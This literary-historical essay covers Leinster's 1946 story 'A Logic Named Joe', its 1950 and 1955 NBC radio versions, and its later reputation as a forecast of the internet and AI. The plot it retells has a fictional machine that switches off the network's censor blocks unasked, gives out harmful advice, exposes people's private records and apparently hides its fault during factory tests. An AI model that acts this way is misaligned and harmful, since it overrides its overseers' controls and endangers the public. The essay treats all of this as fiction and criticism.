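# "A Logic Named Joe" on NBC Radio: Murray Leinster's Computer That Answers Everything

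## The 1946 story and the machine that answers everything

Murray Leinster's *A Logic Named Joe* (1946) is a comic science-fiction story about a faulty household computer that switches off the censors on a national information network, so that every home machine will answer any question. NBC broadcast it twice as a radio play, on *Dimension X* in 1950 and on *X Minus One* in 1955.

Murray Leinster was the pen name of Will F. Jenkins, a Virginian who left school after the eighth grade, kept books for an insurance company in Newark, and quit in 1917 to write full time. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Will F. Jenkins (1896–1975)* puts his output at about 1,800 stories and 74 novels and collections, including westerns, mysteries and love stories (these last mostly as "Louisa Carter Lee"). He was also an inventor, with two patents on a projection system for film effects, and he used some of his ideas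 for gadgets in his fiction. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Leinster, Murray* dates his best work to the decade after the Second World War and includes this story in it. Astounding Science Fiction printed the story in March 1946 under the name Jenkins, probably because the same issue had another story of his, "Adapter", and he tended to use a second name when his usual one was already on the contents page.

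In early 1946 "computer" still usually meant a person who did calculations for a living. *computer / compute* (2025), a history of the word, traces it from people to machines and dates its use without a qualifier for electronic machines to about 1950. The War Department (1946) used both senses in its 16 February press release announcing ENIAC, the first all-electronic general-purpose computer. It called the machine a computer and also mentioned a staff of about 200 trained computers, the people who completed the Army's artillery tables.

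ENIAC filled a room 30 by 50 feet, weighed 30 tons and cost about $400,000. Nobody could type a question into it. According to the War Department's *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946), a scientist had to write down the equations and break them into single additions, multiplications and transfers, and then somebody had to set the switches and connect the units. Penn Today's *Penn's ENIAC, world's first electronic computer, turns 80* (2026) reports that six women did that work, patching the panels together with heavy cables. Ferro and Swedin (2009) point out in *Computer Fiction* that ENIAC was the one electronic computer the public of 1946 might have known about, but Jenkins must have finished his story, which appeared in a March issue, before ENIAC was announced. The Computer History Museum thinks it likely that he had little first-hand knowledge of computing research,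 though he may have read press reports on the work of people like the engineer Vannevar Bush.

Leinster imagined a machine for the living room and called it a "logic". The word "computer" never appears in the story; the closest term is a passing mention of a "computin' machine".

### How a logic works

The narrator repairs logics for the Logics Company and used to repair televisions. He never gives his name, but an old girlfriend calls him Ducky.

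Ducky explains that a logic looks like a television set with keys where the dials would be. It depends on the Carson Circuit, which can select any one of a practically unlimited number of other circuits. The company connected this circuit to a data service that businesses were already using, added a screen for speed, and found that it had created a new household appliance. The trouble in the story arises because, as Ducky says, the makers are "still findin' out what logics will do".

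The line from each logic runs to the tank, a large building that stores recorded facts and old broadcasts and is linked to all the other tanks in the country. The facts are stored on data plates, and technicians keep adding to them. When someone types a request, the logic closes relays (electrically operated switches) in the tank. These connect the logic to whatever the person asked for, and the result appears on the screen. A request for a television station brings up its programme. A request for a friend's phone connects the two logics, and the friends can see each other as they talk. A request for the weather, a share price or the winner of today's race at Hialeah brings up the answer.

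Before anything went wrong with it, the network also did arithmetic, kept accounts, and served as a consulting chemist, physicist and astronomer. It was therefore already giving users answers that it had to calculate or put together from several facts.

The plot depends on two features of the normal system. The first is that the tank never starts anything by itself. Only a logic can close a relay, and an ordinary logic does so only to fetch what its user has punched for. The second is the censor block, or censor circuit, which stops forbidden requests and returns the message "Public Policy Forbids This Service." Ducky's main reason for having the blocks is that children would otherwise ask about things they are too young to know, though he hints at other reasons. The blocks also restrict some material to particular people, such as a film of a fertility dance that only anthropology professors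 and postgraduate medical students may see. Blocked information remains stored on its plates, but the user can't get it.

### What goes wrong with Joe

Joe comes off the assembly line on 3 August with a fault too small for the factory's precision gauges to measure. It passes the tests, and late on Saturday night the company installs it in the Korlanovitch family's second-floor flat. (Ferro and Swedin mistakenly place it on a desk in the home of the narrator, Ducky. Joe gets there only at the end of the story, and only to the cellar.) On Sunday the children watch their shows, and at noon the family drives off without turning Joe off.

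By two o'clock a notice appears on other people's logics for a new offer, which the story calls logics service. It announces that logics can now give "not only consultive but directive service", and it invites people to ask when they want to do something and don't know how. Logics had always offered consultive service, in which the user asks for a fact or a calculation and gets it. With directive service, the user names a goal and gets a plan for reaching it.

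Joe has set this up in two hours from an empty flat. It has gone through the data plates, closed relays in the tank, and blocked all the censor circuits. The resulting pattern of relays makes every other logic on the network offer the service and use Joe's work to provide it. Most of this is ordinary behaviour for a logic, which closes relays all day, but Joe does it without waiting for a request.

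Ducky insists that Joe "ain't vicious" and is nothing like the ambitious robots in magazines who decide to wipe out the human race. In his account, Joe wants to work right, as any machine would, and has found useful things for logics to do that people hadn't thought of. The censor blocks had to go because "they hampered the service he figured logics should give humanity". Joe never explains itself, and Ducky is guessing at all this as he pieces the events together afterwards. Even the name Joe is Ducky's own, which he settles on later while brooding about the thing.

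The repairmen are playing pinochle when they learn of the new service, and one of them jokingly asks it how to get rid of his wife. He expects the censor's message, but the machine asks whether she is blonde or brunette. It then explains that an ingredient of green shoe polish, which he can hide in pea soup, will kill a blonde woman and nobody else. It adds that no human experiment has shown this and calls the discovery "a product of logics service".

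Some of what the logics now give out, such as the restricted film or a neighbour's age, was on the data plates all along, and only the censors or the ordinary limits of the service had kept it from the public. The poison was not on any plate, and Joe derived it by combining recorded facts that nobody had put together before, which Ducky calls "integrating" them. Ducky says that working out how to poison a man's wife differs only in degree from working out a cube root, and he takes it for granted that the result is correct because a logic can no more make a mistake than any other calculating machine. This implies that questions laboratories have failed to settle can be answered without new experiments, by combining records that already exist.

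On that premise, the same process produces good and bad answers, and the story mixes them. A drunk on Monroe Avenue asks how to keep his wife from finding out he has been drinking. He learns that a certain shampoo neutralizes alcohol, one teaspoon for each jigger, and he patents it as a drink and gets rich. A boy of fourteen asks how to make a lot of money fast and gets plans for the best counterfeiting device yet known. He spends two thousand credits in the three days the police take to catch him. They can tell his notes from real ones only because he couldn't resist tinkering with the printer. Over the next twenty-four hours there are 54 more robberies than usual, some of which nobody ever figures out.

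An engineer at Mid-Western Electric asks the logic how to get cold emission of electrons, and it tells him. Researchers there have spent thirty years trying to do this, because it would give them vacuum tubes that need no power to heat the filament. Such tubes would have been useful in 1946. By the War Department's figures, ENIAC drew 150 kilowatts, 80 of which went to heating its tubes.

Ducky worries most about people who want to improve everybody else. One man asks how to bring in his own system of social organization at once, without asking whether it would work. The Superior Men, a group who look down on ordinary people, are quietly asking about weapons. A retired preacher wants to cure the human race of lust and learns that he needs only a kind of broadcasting station. His plan comes out when he goes round collecting money to build it. Ducky says the logic would also have told him how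 to pay for it if he had asked, and civilization survives these few hours partly because people are slow to think of the next question.

### How Joe finds Ducky

One request shows the whole method because Joe, unusually, doesn't have the answer. It comes from Laurine, a former girlfriend of Ducky's who has since had four husbands, shot one of them and been acquitted. She has just come to town, and on Monday morning she turns on the logic in her hotel room, sees the notice about the new service, and asks, "How can I find Ducky?"

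The logic asks whether Ducky goes by any other name, and Laurine gives his real one. The name isn't enough, because Ducky has his home logic listed under a private code to keep customers from pestering him. People change these codes so often that the tank keeps no data plates on them. Joe can't work out the code by combining other facts, so he has to get it from a person.

Laurine's screen tells her that a special service will work on her question and that she should leave her logic turned on. She has a drink and goes to sleep. From then on, people in town who try to make a call are first asked for their names. When Ducky's wife tries to ring the butcher, she types her name, and the screen announces a demonstration of a new secretarial service. It recites her age, her address, her charge accounts at every store, her husband's pay and his three arrests, and the time she left him for three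 weeks after a quarrel. It promises that the service will keep her accounts, take her messages and help her locate people, and then it puts her through to the butcher.

She soon discovers that it will do the same for any name she types. The woman next door, who claims to be thirty, is forty-two. Another neighbour has had her husband arrested four times for not supporting her. Ducky's wife rings him, furious, and tells him to stop the machine, then goes back to look up the woman across the street before anyone can.

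Ducky tries to call the tank and gets the same question. He types his own name out of what he calls morbid curiosity. When the screen shows a question about whether anyone ever called him Ducky, he says yes, and a moment later he is looking into Laurine's hotel room.

This is very good problem-solving. Joe needs one person out of a whole town to identify himself, so it asks everybody and waits. Laurine asked for nothing that a censor would have stopped, and Ducky would have been easy to find if he had been in the directory. The search also exposes everyone's private life. Leinster never says whether the secretarial service is a cover for finding Ducky or a sincere new offer that happens to find him. It may be both, and it continues afterwards. When Ducky calls the tank again, he has to get past the question a second time, so he types the name of the old stock clerk at work. He learns some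 surprising things about the clerk's past, and that the clerk has 280 credits in a forgotten bank account.

### The tank, the pay-logic and the cellar

The technician who finally answers at the tank thinks gossip is trivial. His staff have just managed to clamp off the data plates on high explosives and are now trying to cut the relays to any plate that might help with a murder. Meanwhile, requests for counterfeiting instructions are climbing by the minute, and some circuits are moving money between banks for customers who asked for a big balance. Clamping can block access to stored facts, but it is a poor defence against answers that Joe derives. Joe derived the poison from facts about shoe polish and blondes, which nobody would have thought to clamp.

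Ducky tells the technician to shut the tank down. The technician replies that the tank has done the computing for every business office for years. It also distributes 94 per cent of television programmes, carries every call, gives out the news, plane schedules and job openings, and records every business agreement. "Logics *are* civilization!" he says, and if they are shut off, people will have to go back to a way of life they have forgotten how to run. Ducky thinks it over and agrees. The logic has replaced the typewriter, the telephone, the newspaper, the reference library and the filing clerk, and he compares losing it to cavemen giving up fire.

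Neither of them knows that the cause is a single set in a family flat. When the Korlanovitches came home at seven on Sunday evening, the father turned Joe off, which also shut off the whole pattern of relays. The offers vanished from every screen until the children turned the set on again the next morning. This was a good clue, but the staff are looking at the tank, where the damage shows, and nobody asks why the offers stopped on Sunday.

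Ducky reaches the conclusion differently. Laurine has proposed to him and threatened to call his wife, and he has fled in a company car with a spare logic in the back. As he drives, he mutters that life was fine until somebody, "a guy named Joe", came along and squashed everyone's mud pies. This leads him to reason that nothing in the tank can start relays closing, because only logics close them. He also decides that no human could have designed a pattern of relays as complicated as the one behind logics service, so a logic must have done it.

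He stops at a restaurant, puts a coin in the pay-logic and asks whether a logic could be modified to help with long-term planning beyond human brains. The screen answers that it definitely could. He asks how big the changes would be, and the screen answers that they are microscopic, too fine for present gauges, and can come about only through an extremely unlikely accident that has happened once. Then he asks how one could get hold of that accident for "this highly necessary work", and the screen gives him the Korlanovitches' address.

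Ducky is sweating in case the machine grows suspicious, and he is counting on the rule that logics can't lie. Earlier in the story he half suggests that Joe may have hidden its difference during the factory tests to avoid being scrapped. If so, it is odd that Joe reveals itself here, but Ducky words every question to sound like the start of a job offer, and a machine whose one ambition is to be useful has no reason to refuse.

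Ducky tells the Korlanovitch children that their logic is about to break down and connects the spare. They are watching the restricted film of the fertility dance, and he blushes. He unplugs Joe and punches for his own office on the new set, and the office comes up without an offer of service appearing first.

He reports that he smashed Joe, pays for it and puts it in his cellar, telling nobody what happened. If he handed it in, the company would inspect the set and salvage its parts, even if he broke something first, and the faulty part might go into another logic and start everything again.

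He doesn't destroy Joe, either. On the first page he admits that he sometimes thinks of turning Joe on and sometimes of taking an ax to it, and by the last page he is no nearer to deciding. He is afraid of Laurine and of all the people with plans for the world. But Joe could make him a couple of million dollars, and if he gets tired of being old, he could connect it long enough to ask how an old man can stop being old. He has no doubt that Joe would find out and tell him. He adds that the public couldn't have that answer, since the old have to make room for the young, so he would be keeping the censor block for everyone except himself. He reflects that the world is pretty good now that Joe is off, and that maybe he will turn Joe on just long enough to learn how to stay in it. The story then breaks off mid-sentence with "But on the other hand, maybe—"

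## The NBC radio versions of 1950 and 1955

NBC adapted the story as a half-hour comedy for *Dimension X* in the summer of 1950 and performed the same script on *X Minus One* in 1955. The radio version has a more settled ending than the magazine story.

*Dimension X* was an anthology series that NBC ran without a sponsor from 8 April 1950 to 29 September 1951, in 50 half-hour episodes. It was among the earliest science-fiction series for adults on American radio, and it mainly adapted published stories. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the series describes a partnership with the magazine *Astounding*, which supplied the stories for most of the scripts and carried advertisements for the series.

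OTRR's *Dimension X*, an episode log by radio collectors, lists three episodes based on Leinster's stories: "The Lost" in May 1950, "A Logic Named Joe" six weeks later, and "First Contact" in September 1951.

The series was cheap to make. Its first producer, Van Woodward, remembered a budget of about $2,000 a week, according to *Dear Editor* (Keeler, 2019), a study based on NBC's papers. The average radio programme then cost $5,000 to $8,000 an episode. In August 1951, a trade magazine put the weekly cost of *Dimension X* higher, at $2,941, but that was still less than 60 percent of the low end of that range. NBC saved money partly by using staff it already had under contract.

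In 1950 nearly 95 per cent of American households had a radio and only about 9 per cent had a television. Leinster's logic looks like a television set, so most listeners had to picture a machine that resembled something they didn't own.

### The broadcast of 1 July 1950

"A Logic Named Joe" aired on Saturday evening, 1 July 1950, as the thirteenth episode of *Dimension X*. Claris A. Ross wrote the script and Edward King directed it, according to Small House of Everything's *Dimension X* (2019). Two NBC staff writers, Ernest Kinoy and George Lefferts, wrote most of the series' scripts. Ross wrote only this one and an adaptation of Kurt Vonnegut's "Report on the Barnhouse Effect".

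Norman Rose, the regular narrator, was the announcer, and the best-known cast members were Joseph Julian and Roger De Koven. Both had already worked on the series. Two weeks earlier, in Ray Bradbury's "Zero Hour", De Koven had played a father who thinks his daughter's talk of an alien invasion is a game until the aliens arrive.

The actors performed "A Logic Named Joe" live, as they had the twelve episodes before it. The broadcast started 30 seconds late because the NBC newsroom broke in to report that American troops had begun moving into Korea, according to Sherwood's *Dimension X*, a write-up for the magazine Tangent Online. The following week, NBC began recording the series in advance on tape. Tape was so new that NBC had to record "Mars Is Heaven!" repeatedly, which OTRR blames on an engineer who kept erasing the tape while editing it.

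The bulletin also helps date the broadcast. Ferro and Swedin give 1 June, but the episode logs list 1 July, which must be right because the Korean War didn't begin until 25 June. The series also aired on Saturdays at that point, and 1 June was a Thursday.

Leinster's fee was $200. His agent took $20 and the book publisher Shasta took $36, a fifth of what remained, leaving him $144. If Woodward remembered the budget correctly, the story accounted for about a tenth of that week's spending.

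NBC's own censors had just become more watchful. After "Zero Hour", in which children help the invaders and prepare to kill their parents, a woman in New Jersey wrote to complain that the programme planted "the seeds of destruction in young minds". Stockton Helffrich, who ran the department that vetted scripts, replied on 22 June that the series was for adults. The same day, he privately told Woodward that she had a point. He said that the show was on at eight o'clock, when children did listen, and that nobody had shown him the script beforehand, so he was asking his script readers to look more closely at science fiction with too much horror in it.

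"A Logic Named Joe" aired nine days later. The complaints Keeler found in NBC's files concern three other episodes, so this one seems to have caused no trouble, although the original story includes a recipe for poisoning a wife and a scene in which children watch a film meant for anthropologists. Helffrich's worry about who might be listening is much the same as Ducky's main reason for having censor blocks.

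### The second production

*X Minus One* began in April 1955 as a revival of *Dimension X* and ran until January 1958. SFE's *X Minus One* lists 126 episodes and gives Astounding as the series' partner until February 1956, when the rival magazine Galaxy took over. NBC broadcast "A Logic Named Joe" on 28 December 1955, in the last weeks of the Astounding partnership and again without a sponsor.

According to the credits in *Boxcars711Old Time Radio Pod* (2009), the 1955 version used the 1950 script, with Ross still named as adaptor (though now spelled "Clarice"). Daniel Sutter directed this time, William Welch produced, and Fred Collins was the announcer. The cast was Wendell Holmes, Guy Repp, William Zuckert, Walter Kinsella, Bob Hastings, Mandel Kramer, Joey Fallon, Marylou Forster, Pam Thomas, Mary Patton and Joseph Julian, who had also been in the first production. The recording lasts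 29 minutes and 3 seconds, 20 seconds less than the 1950 one.

This episode was the third in three weeks for which NBC reused a *Dimension X* script. RadioGOLDINdex's *X Minus One*, from a catalogue of radio recordings, traces "To the Future", broadcast on 14 December, to a *Dimension X* script of May 1950, and "Marionettes Inc.", broadcast on 21 December, to one first aired in August 1951. Accounts of *X Minus One* often say that its first 15 episodes were new performances of *Dimension X* scripts and that new material followed, but OTR Plot Spot's *X Minus One* numbers "Marionettes" as the thirtieth episode.

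### From the page to the microphone

Sherwood judges that the play follows the original "fairly closely for an adaptation". Ross had to shorten the printed story because it would take around forty minutes to read aloud, and the broadcast had less than thirty, including the announcements.

Ross also set the story in a particular year, 1974, according to two listeners' blog posts, *We Were Warned* (2023) and *Friday's Favorite OTR* (2014). Leinster names no year, but Ducky talks about "the nineteen hundreds" as a time when people still needed typewriters and office files, which suggests he lives in a later century. Ross's date was only 24 years after the 1950 broadcast, and most of her listeners could expect to live to see it. It also fits the printed story, perhaps by accident, since Ducky saves civilization there on Monday, 5 August, and that date fell on a Monday in 1974.

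The machine was harder to present on radio. Leinster's characters punch keys and read the replies, and much of his plot consists of words on a screen, including the offer of the new service, the poison, the list of a wife's charge accounts, and the address where Ducky finds Joe. None of this makes a sound, so somebody in the play has to say it. Typing the questions was easier to convey. A reader's comment under *Friday's Favorite OTR* mentions that the characters use an old typewriter keyboard, which any listener in 1950 would have recognized by its sound. In the printed story, logics have made both typewriters and radios unnecessary.

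The hosts of The Shiver Show, a podcast about old radio drama, call the sound design inventive and the performances by Julian and De Koven sharp. They also like the theme music, which they describe as kooky.

In print, most of the comedy is in Ducky's voice. He reports a catastrophe in the tone he might use for a burned-out coil, and in one sentence he has the logics telling one person how to serve leftover soup and another how to get rid of a torso in the cellar. A play with several speakers can't rely as much on one man's deadpan. *We Were Warned* describes characters "played for laughs", with broadly drawn repairmen, bratty children and weak-willed fathers. The repairmen and the children come from Leinster, but he gives the children little to do, and Ducky's own never appear. Besides Ducky, the only father with a part in the plot is Mr. Korlanovitch, and his part is small. Ross or the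 actors seem to have made more of the families than Leinster did.

Ross may also have given the hero a full name. Mindstream Players, which later performed the play online, calls him Frank "Ducky" Gallegher in the notes to *Dimension X A Logic Named Joe Re-creation* (2022). The name isn't in the printed story, and the company says it used the unaltered 1950 script, so the name probably comes from Ross.

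Other details are less certain. Sherwood's example of what the network refuses to tell people is how to kill a neighbour's dog. The printed story has no dog, and the repairman asks about his wife instead, so the example is either a softer one from the script or Sherwood's own. The play did include murder, since *Friday's Favorite OTR* mentions questions about planning a perfect one. Sherwood also writes of "a few days of worldwide panic", but in print the trouble lasts about a day, with a night's rest in the middle, and the tanks are linked only across the country.

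Ross kept the marriage plot. In Sherwood's description, a poor repairman has to save his marriage from a lovesick former girlfriend and the world from one malfunctioning logic. The second plot depends on the first, because Ducky leaves the office and finds Joe only because he is running from Laurine.

John Walker, a co-founder of the software company Autodesk, was probably mistaken when he wrote in an appreciation of the story that it anticipated the defeat of censorship by "an (insufferably) clever youth". He was describing the printed story, which has no such person. The closest is a fourteen-year-old boy who wants money, but he asks his question after Joe has already blocked the censors. The play doesn't seem to have a clever youth either. In Sherwood's account, Joe gets round the safety feature and passes the method on to the other logics, and the notes to the Mindstream version also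 locate the change in Joe. Walker may have been thinking of one of the bratty children.

### The tidy ending

Walker reports that the radio version was shorter than the story and replaced its ambiguous ending with "a nice, clean wrapping up of the package". He thinks the story's essence survived.

He is right about the danger of a machine that will tell anybody anything. People still ask for things they shouldn't have, and the hero still has to stop the machine. In the Mindstream notes, Ducky pulls the plug to save society "from its own appetite for information at any cost", which fairly describes most of the printed story too.

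In print, Leinster gives Ducky the same appetite as the customers and frames the rescue with Ducky's indecision about what to do with the machine in his cellar. The repair leaves him as the only person in the world who can use Joe. With a clean ending, only the customers are tempted, and the temptation ends when somebody deals with the faulty set. The play is then about an accident and the repairman who fixes it.

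The printed story also leaves Laurine's part of the plot unresolved. She hasn't telephoned by the time Ducky gets home, and his first reason for leaving Joe switched off is that he won't risk it "while Laurine is livin'". His fear of one woman is partly what protects civilization, which is a weak safeguard and a good joke, though the joke works only if Joe could still be switched back on.

There were ordinary reasons to change this. A reader can turn back to the first page and notice that Ducky was already wavering, but a radio audience heard the play only once, and the next week's play had different characters. Listeners might also have mistaken a sentence that breaks off for a fault in the broadcast, particularly on a night when a news bulletin had already interrupted the programme.

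### Later performances and the recordings

In November 2008, Counter-Productions Theatre Company in Rhode Island staged "A Logic Named Joe" with two other *X Minus One* plays, "The Parade" and "Hallucination Orbit". Mindstream Players streamed their performance live so that the audience could watch the actors perform a radio play. Tom Konkle directed it and was one of the eleven cast members. The podcast version, from January 2022, runs 40 minutes, about ten minutes longer than NBC's time slot.

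Both NBC series have survived unusually well, given how much live radio of the period went unrecorded. All 50 episodes of *Dimension X* survive and, according to SFE, probably all of *X Minus One* does too. Encyclopedia Virginia offers the Internet Archive's copy of the 1950 broadcast of "A Logic Named Joe", and Old Time Sci-Fi Radio's *Dimension X* (2025) is a remaster of the same performance. Most circulating copies still open with the news from Korea.

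## How the story came to be read as a forecast of the internet

Readers of *Astounding* voted "A Logic Named Joe" the best story in its issue. John W. Campbell, the magazine's editor, printed such rankings under the heading The Analytical Laboratory, which Silverberg (2025) describes in *Science Fiction Predicts the Future* as a reader popularity vote. Nobody voting in 1946 could compare Leinster's machine with a real one, and he became known as a prophet much later.

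In the meantime, Fredric Brown and Mack Reynolds reprinted the story in their 1953 anthology *Science Fiction Carnival*, and a paperback followed in 1957. A 1962 Canadian film, *The Living Machine*, drew on the story about a decade before the first personal computers.

### From "home computer" to "internet"

The most quoted early verdict is Isaac Asimov's, from a 1982 anthology of science fiction first published in 1946. *The Oddball, the Whacky, and the Prophetic in Short SF* (Truesdale, 2007) reprints part of it. Asimov wrote that the old stories a science-fiction writer envies are the ones that get things right, and that Jenkins seemed to have had "some sort of pipeline into the 1980's". He added that a reader had only to change "logics" to "home computers" and adjust a few other words.

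In 1982, Asimov could see home computers around him, but the general public used nothing like the network Leinster had also described. The Computer History Museum dates the Arpanet, the research network from which the internet grew, to 1969, and the World Wide Web to the early 1990s. In September 1998, Kirkus Reviews was still praising Leinster for writing about computers early. It called the story "the first computer-paranoia yarn" and joked about Bill Gates.

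By March 2001 the emphasis had moved to the internet. Robert Wilfred Franson (2001), reviewing the story on his website Troynovant, sorted its inventions into five "desktop ideas" and sixteen "internet ideas". The following year, someone in an online discussion group asked whether any science-fiction author had described the internet. Austin (2002) replied with the title of Leinster's story and a link to Franson's page.

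Truesdale made the strongest claim in a column for *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, ranking the story among the top three or four predictive short stories in the genre. He thought Leinster was "righteously dead on" about the home computer and the internet. He also wondered what Asimov would have written 25 years later, when the global internet existed.

Steven H Silver (2012), reviewing a Leinster collection named after the story, reported that it was commonly described as the only science-fiction story to predict the internet accurately. HiLobrow's *Murray Leinster* (2013) adds "Yes: the Internet!" to its description of the linked tanks. Asimov's Science Fiction's *Archives* lists a 2014 column by Silverberg titled "Borges, Leinster, Google". In 2016 Charlie Jane Anders published *The 1946 Story That Predicted How Crazy the Internet Could Get* on io9, Gizmodo's science-fiction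 site. Her article also quotes Shaun Nichols of The Register, who praises Leinster for seeing the market for home computers nearly a decade before Steve Jobs was born.

These verdicts are not fully independent. Truesdale quotes Asimov, Austin cites Franson, and Anders quotes both the museum and The Register. University of Kentucky lecture notes list the story's predictions partly in the same words as Franson's review. Many of the writers were also defending science fiction. Franson, Anders and Walker all begin with the complaint that the genre failed to foresee the personal computer or the internet, and they answer it with Leinster's story, which is a very good counterexample.

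### Checking the story against the internet

The logics closely resemble online search. Even before Joe interferes, a logic's owner can type a question as obscure as who was mistress of the White House under President Garfield and get the answer. The story also has video on demand, which television viewers in 1946 did not have. When the Korlanovitches come back for their forgotten lunch, they catch one of the children punching for the previous week's Kiddie Shows.

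Leinster's video calls work much like real ones, including the private codes that keep unwanted callers away. Walker cites an earlier example, an 1898 story by Mark Twain in which a "telelectroscope", connected to the world's telephone systems, lets people anywhere see and discuss the day's events. Walker also credits Leinster with a global network, but the tanks in his story reach only across the country. Leinster added the store of facts behind the screen and the idea that one household machine would do the work of the telephone, the television and the reference library.

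Leinster was also right that personal records would sit in distant machines where strangers might get at them. Ducky's wife complains that the new service has recited her debts and her husband's arrests. Ducky assumes that the tank controls who can see such details, and tells her it must release them only to the logic in the person's own home, but she has already looked up the neighbours. In the story all the records come through one service, whereas banks, shops, employers and governments now hold them separately. That makes it harder to put together everything about one person, but the worry that strangers could see these records remains.

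The censor blocks also have real counterparts. The museum notes that software for shielding children is nearly as old as the Web, and that several countries block particular sites. Leinster's blocks are part of the network and apply to everyone without special permission. Real filtering is much patchier, since parents install some of it and governments impose some.

The technician's refusal to shut down the tank may be the story's closest match to the internet. In 1946, when very few people had any reason to think about it, Leinster saw that people would stop maintaining the older ways of doing things once the network did them better, and that eventually nobody could turn the network off, even in an emergency.

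The story's most obvious error as a forecast is its hardware. The museum points out that relays were large and too slow for the work Leinster gives them, but it likens his data plates to the disk platters that IBM introduced in the 1950s, though he gives little detail. The story also has no software. Joe changes the network by closing switches, and nobody writes or installs a program, although Franson credits the story with "interactive customizable software". The word "software" didn't exist yet, and Walker says sources date it to 1953 or 1958.

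Leinster's tank fills a large building, and much of what people use online now sits in data centres the size of warehouses. Critics could also count the tank's size against him, but that objection was stronger when the personal computer was new and seemed to be bringing everything onto the desk.

Leinster's more serious mistake was failing to foresee that users would fill the internet with their own material, and that a good deal of it would be wrong. In the story, technicians dig out facts and put them on data plates, and the public asks for them. People can call each other, and the tank records their business agreements, but nobody publishes anything or argues with strangers in public. The only rumours are the true ones Joe hands out, and nobody ever gets conflicting answers.

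This weakens Austin's answer in the 2002 discussion. The person asking wanted a network that the public could both reach and control. In Leinster's story, the public controls nothing until Joe breaks the censors, and even then people can only ask more questions. Another reader there suggested John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider*, which is a better answer in that respect because it has home terminals, hacking and viruses.

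### One tank or many

Leinster's story describes many connected tanks. Ducky says that his tank is "hooked in with all the other tanks all over the country", and that every fact is on a plate "in some tank somewhere", which implies that the tanks divide the facts among them. The Computer History Museum instead contrasts "the Tank", a single machine to which every computer connects, with the Arpanet, a decentralized network of interconnected nodes, although its essay elsewhere refers to "Tanks" in the plural and calls them large data servers. HiLobrow, which describes a distributed system of servers, is closer to the text.

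The museum still has a point about control, because a logic can reach another logic, even one next door, only through the relays in a tank. The arrangement resembles the telephone system of Leinster's day, with its exchanges wired to one another and a handset in each home. The logic network has many centres, but the households all depend on them.

The museum also says that, unlike the network in the story, the internet has no single owner, and no single entity can truly control what people see on it. The contrast in ownership mostly holds, although Leinster never says outright who owns the tanks. The censor's message appeals to "public policy", which suggests that someone outside the Logics Company makes the rules. But that company is the only firm Leinster mentions in connection with the network, so a customer who disliked the censor blocks would have no competitor to switch to.

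### Whether the story influenced anyone

Campbell believed that a story could come true because somebody read it and built what it described. In a November 1949 editorial, which Silverberg quotes, he wrote that a desirable and attainable idea "has a chance of forcing itself into reality by its very existence".

Campbell's example was the issue the reader was holding, dated November 1949. A year earlier, a student named Richard Hoen had sent in a joke letter reviewing that issue, which didn't exist yet, and praising stories by Robert Heinlein, A. E. van Vogt and others. Campbell asked the writers to produce stories with the titles Hoen had invented, and nearly the whole imaginary issue appeared on schedule. Hoen had forgotten the letter by then and had to be reminded of it.

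In that case the causal chain is complete, because Campbell read the prediction and had the power to carry it out. Ferro and Swedin looked for evidence that "A Logic Named Joe" influenced real computing and found none. According to the museum, direct influence of science fiction on technology is generally hard to find, and it is far easier to find people who came to love science through fiction. Some future engineer may well have read Leinster in a paperback and remembered him. That would be a real but faint effect, and it wouldn't explain the internet's features.

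A story and a technology can also resemble each other without any influence, when the writer and the engineers start from the same material. Truesdale says government agents visited Campbell over Cleve Cartmill's "Deadline", a 1944 story that described how to make an atomic bomb while the real bomb was still secret. Campbell showed them that everything in it had already been published. Leinster's case is less extreme, but he too drew on things his readers knew, such as telephone exchanges, television and office machines, and on whatever he had picked up from the press about computing.

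### Whether prediction is the right test

Silver thinks the story owes its standing to its prediction of the internet. Without that, he writes, it would seem dated, though still enjoyable. He is referring to its social world, which comes from before women sought political and economic equality. The story's two main women are a wife who looks up her neighbours' secrets and a dangerous blonde, and Ducky explains that logics "don't work good on women. Only on things that make sense."

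The 1946 vote is a partial answer, because it shows that the story could win readers before anyone credited it with a prediction. But those readers probably found the jokes about wives less tiresome than Silver does, so the vote can't show that the story would have lasted without the prediction. Truesdale quotes Anthony Boucher, a magazine editor who complained in 1959 that after the first satellites, people treated science fiction as out of date because its prophecies had come true. By contrast, people come to Leinster's story because its prophecy came true.

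Hindsight is a bigger problem, because Leinster published about 1,800 stories and nobody checks the rest against modern inventions. Truesdale, though enthusiastic, says that science-fiction writers proposed wild ideas and a few of them came true.

Admirers are just as selective within this story. Logics service also gives people tiny wheels that turn forever, driven by the random motion of molecules, a way to transmute metals that is profitable only for radium, and a machine that lets a boy remove a bank's gold reserve, apparently through extra dimensions. Their lists of the story's predictions omit these inventions or dismiss them as comedy. That is partly fair, since the network is the premise and the gadgets are mostly gags. But a reader in 1946 could not have known which of the story's inventions would end up in people's homes.

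The defenders have the better case on the change from "home computer" to "internet", even though it might look as if each generation simply finds its own machine in the text. The linked tanks, the calls and the share prices were in the story all along, and Asimov's readers could have pointed to them in 1982. Leinster's description gained matches because it was specific, not because it was vague enough to fit any new event.

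Several of the people who rate the story as a prediction also say that prediction isn't the purpose of science fiction. Truesdale opens his column by denying that it was ever the genre's aim. Franson (2002), in *Schmitz's ComWeb*, which is about another early fictional network, concedes that the genre's business is "speculative entertainment". Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, endorses Ursula Le Guin's remark that science fiction "is not predictive; it is descriptive", but then awards points to a long list of stories for how well they predicted artificial intelligence.

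The museum offers a better reason to admire the story, which is Leinster's understanding of people and how they deal with machines. That understanding holds up even where the engineering fails. Leinster gives the public access to all facts, and a bank president jokingly asks how to rob his own bank, then yells for the police when the logic tells him. Wives check up on their husbands, and children learn about sex. Leinster could have observed such behavior in 1946 without predicting anything, which is roughly what Le Guin meant. He needed foresight only to see that people would behave the same way, from the first afternoon, with a machine that knew everything.

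## How far the story fits today's AI assistants

Some readers now see artificial intelligence in the story as well as the internet. Sherwood, writing about the 1950 broadcast, finds much of its interest in how Joe combines unrelated data to reach conclusions that people would never have guessed. He compares this with AI programs that design car frames in shapes no human designer would think of. He allows that the play may be a warning about AI or just "a goofy story" about a repairman.

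In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on thinking machines in myth and fiction, Beall calls the story "almost prescient". He uses it as an example of the period when writers treated computers as an indirect threat, which fits, because Joe does most of its damage through the people it advises. Beall also writes that Joe became sentient and learned to pool the processing power of millions of logics. In Leinster's vaguer account, Ducky says only that the fault made Joe "a individual" and imagines it exploring the data plates in the tank.

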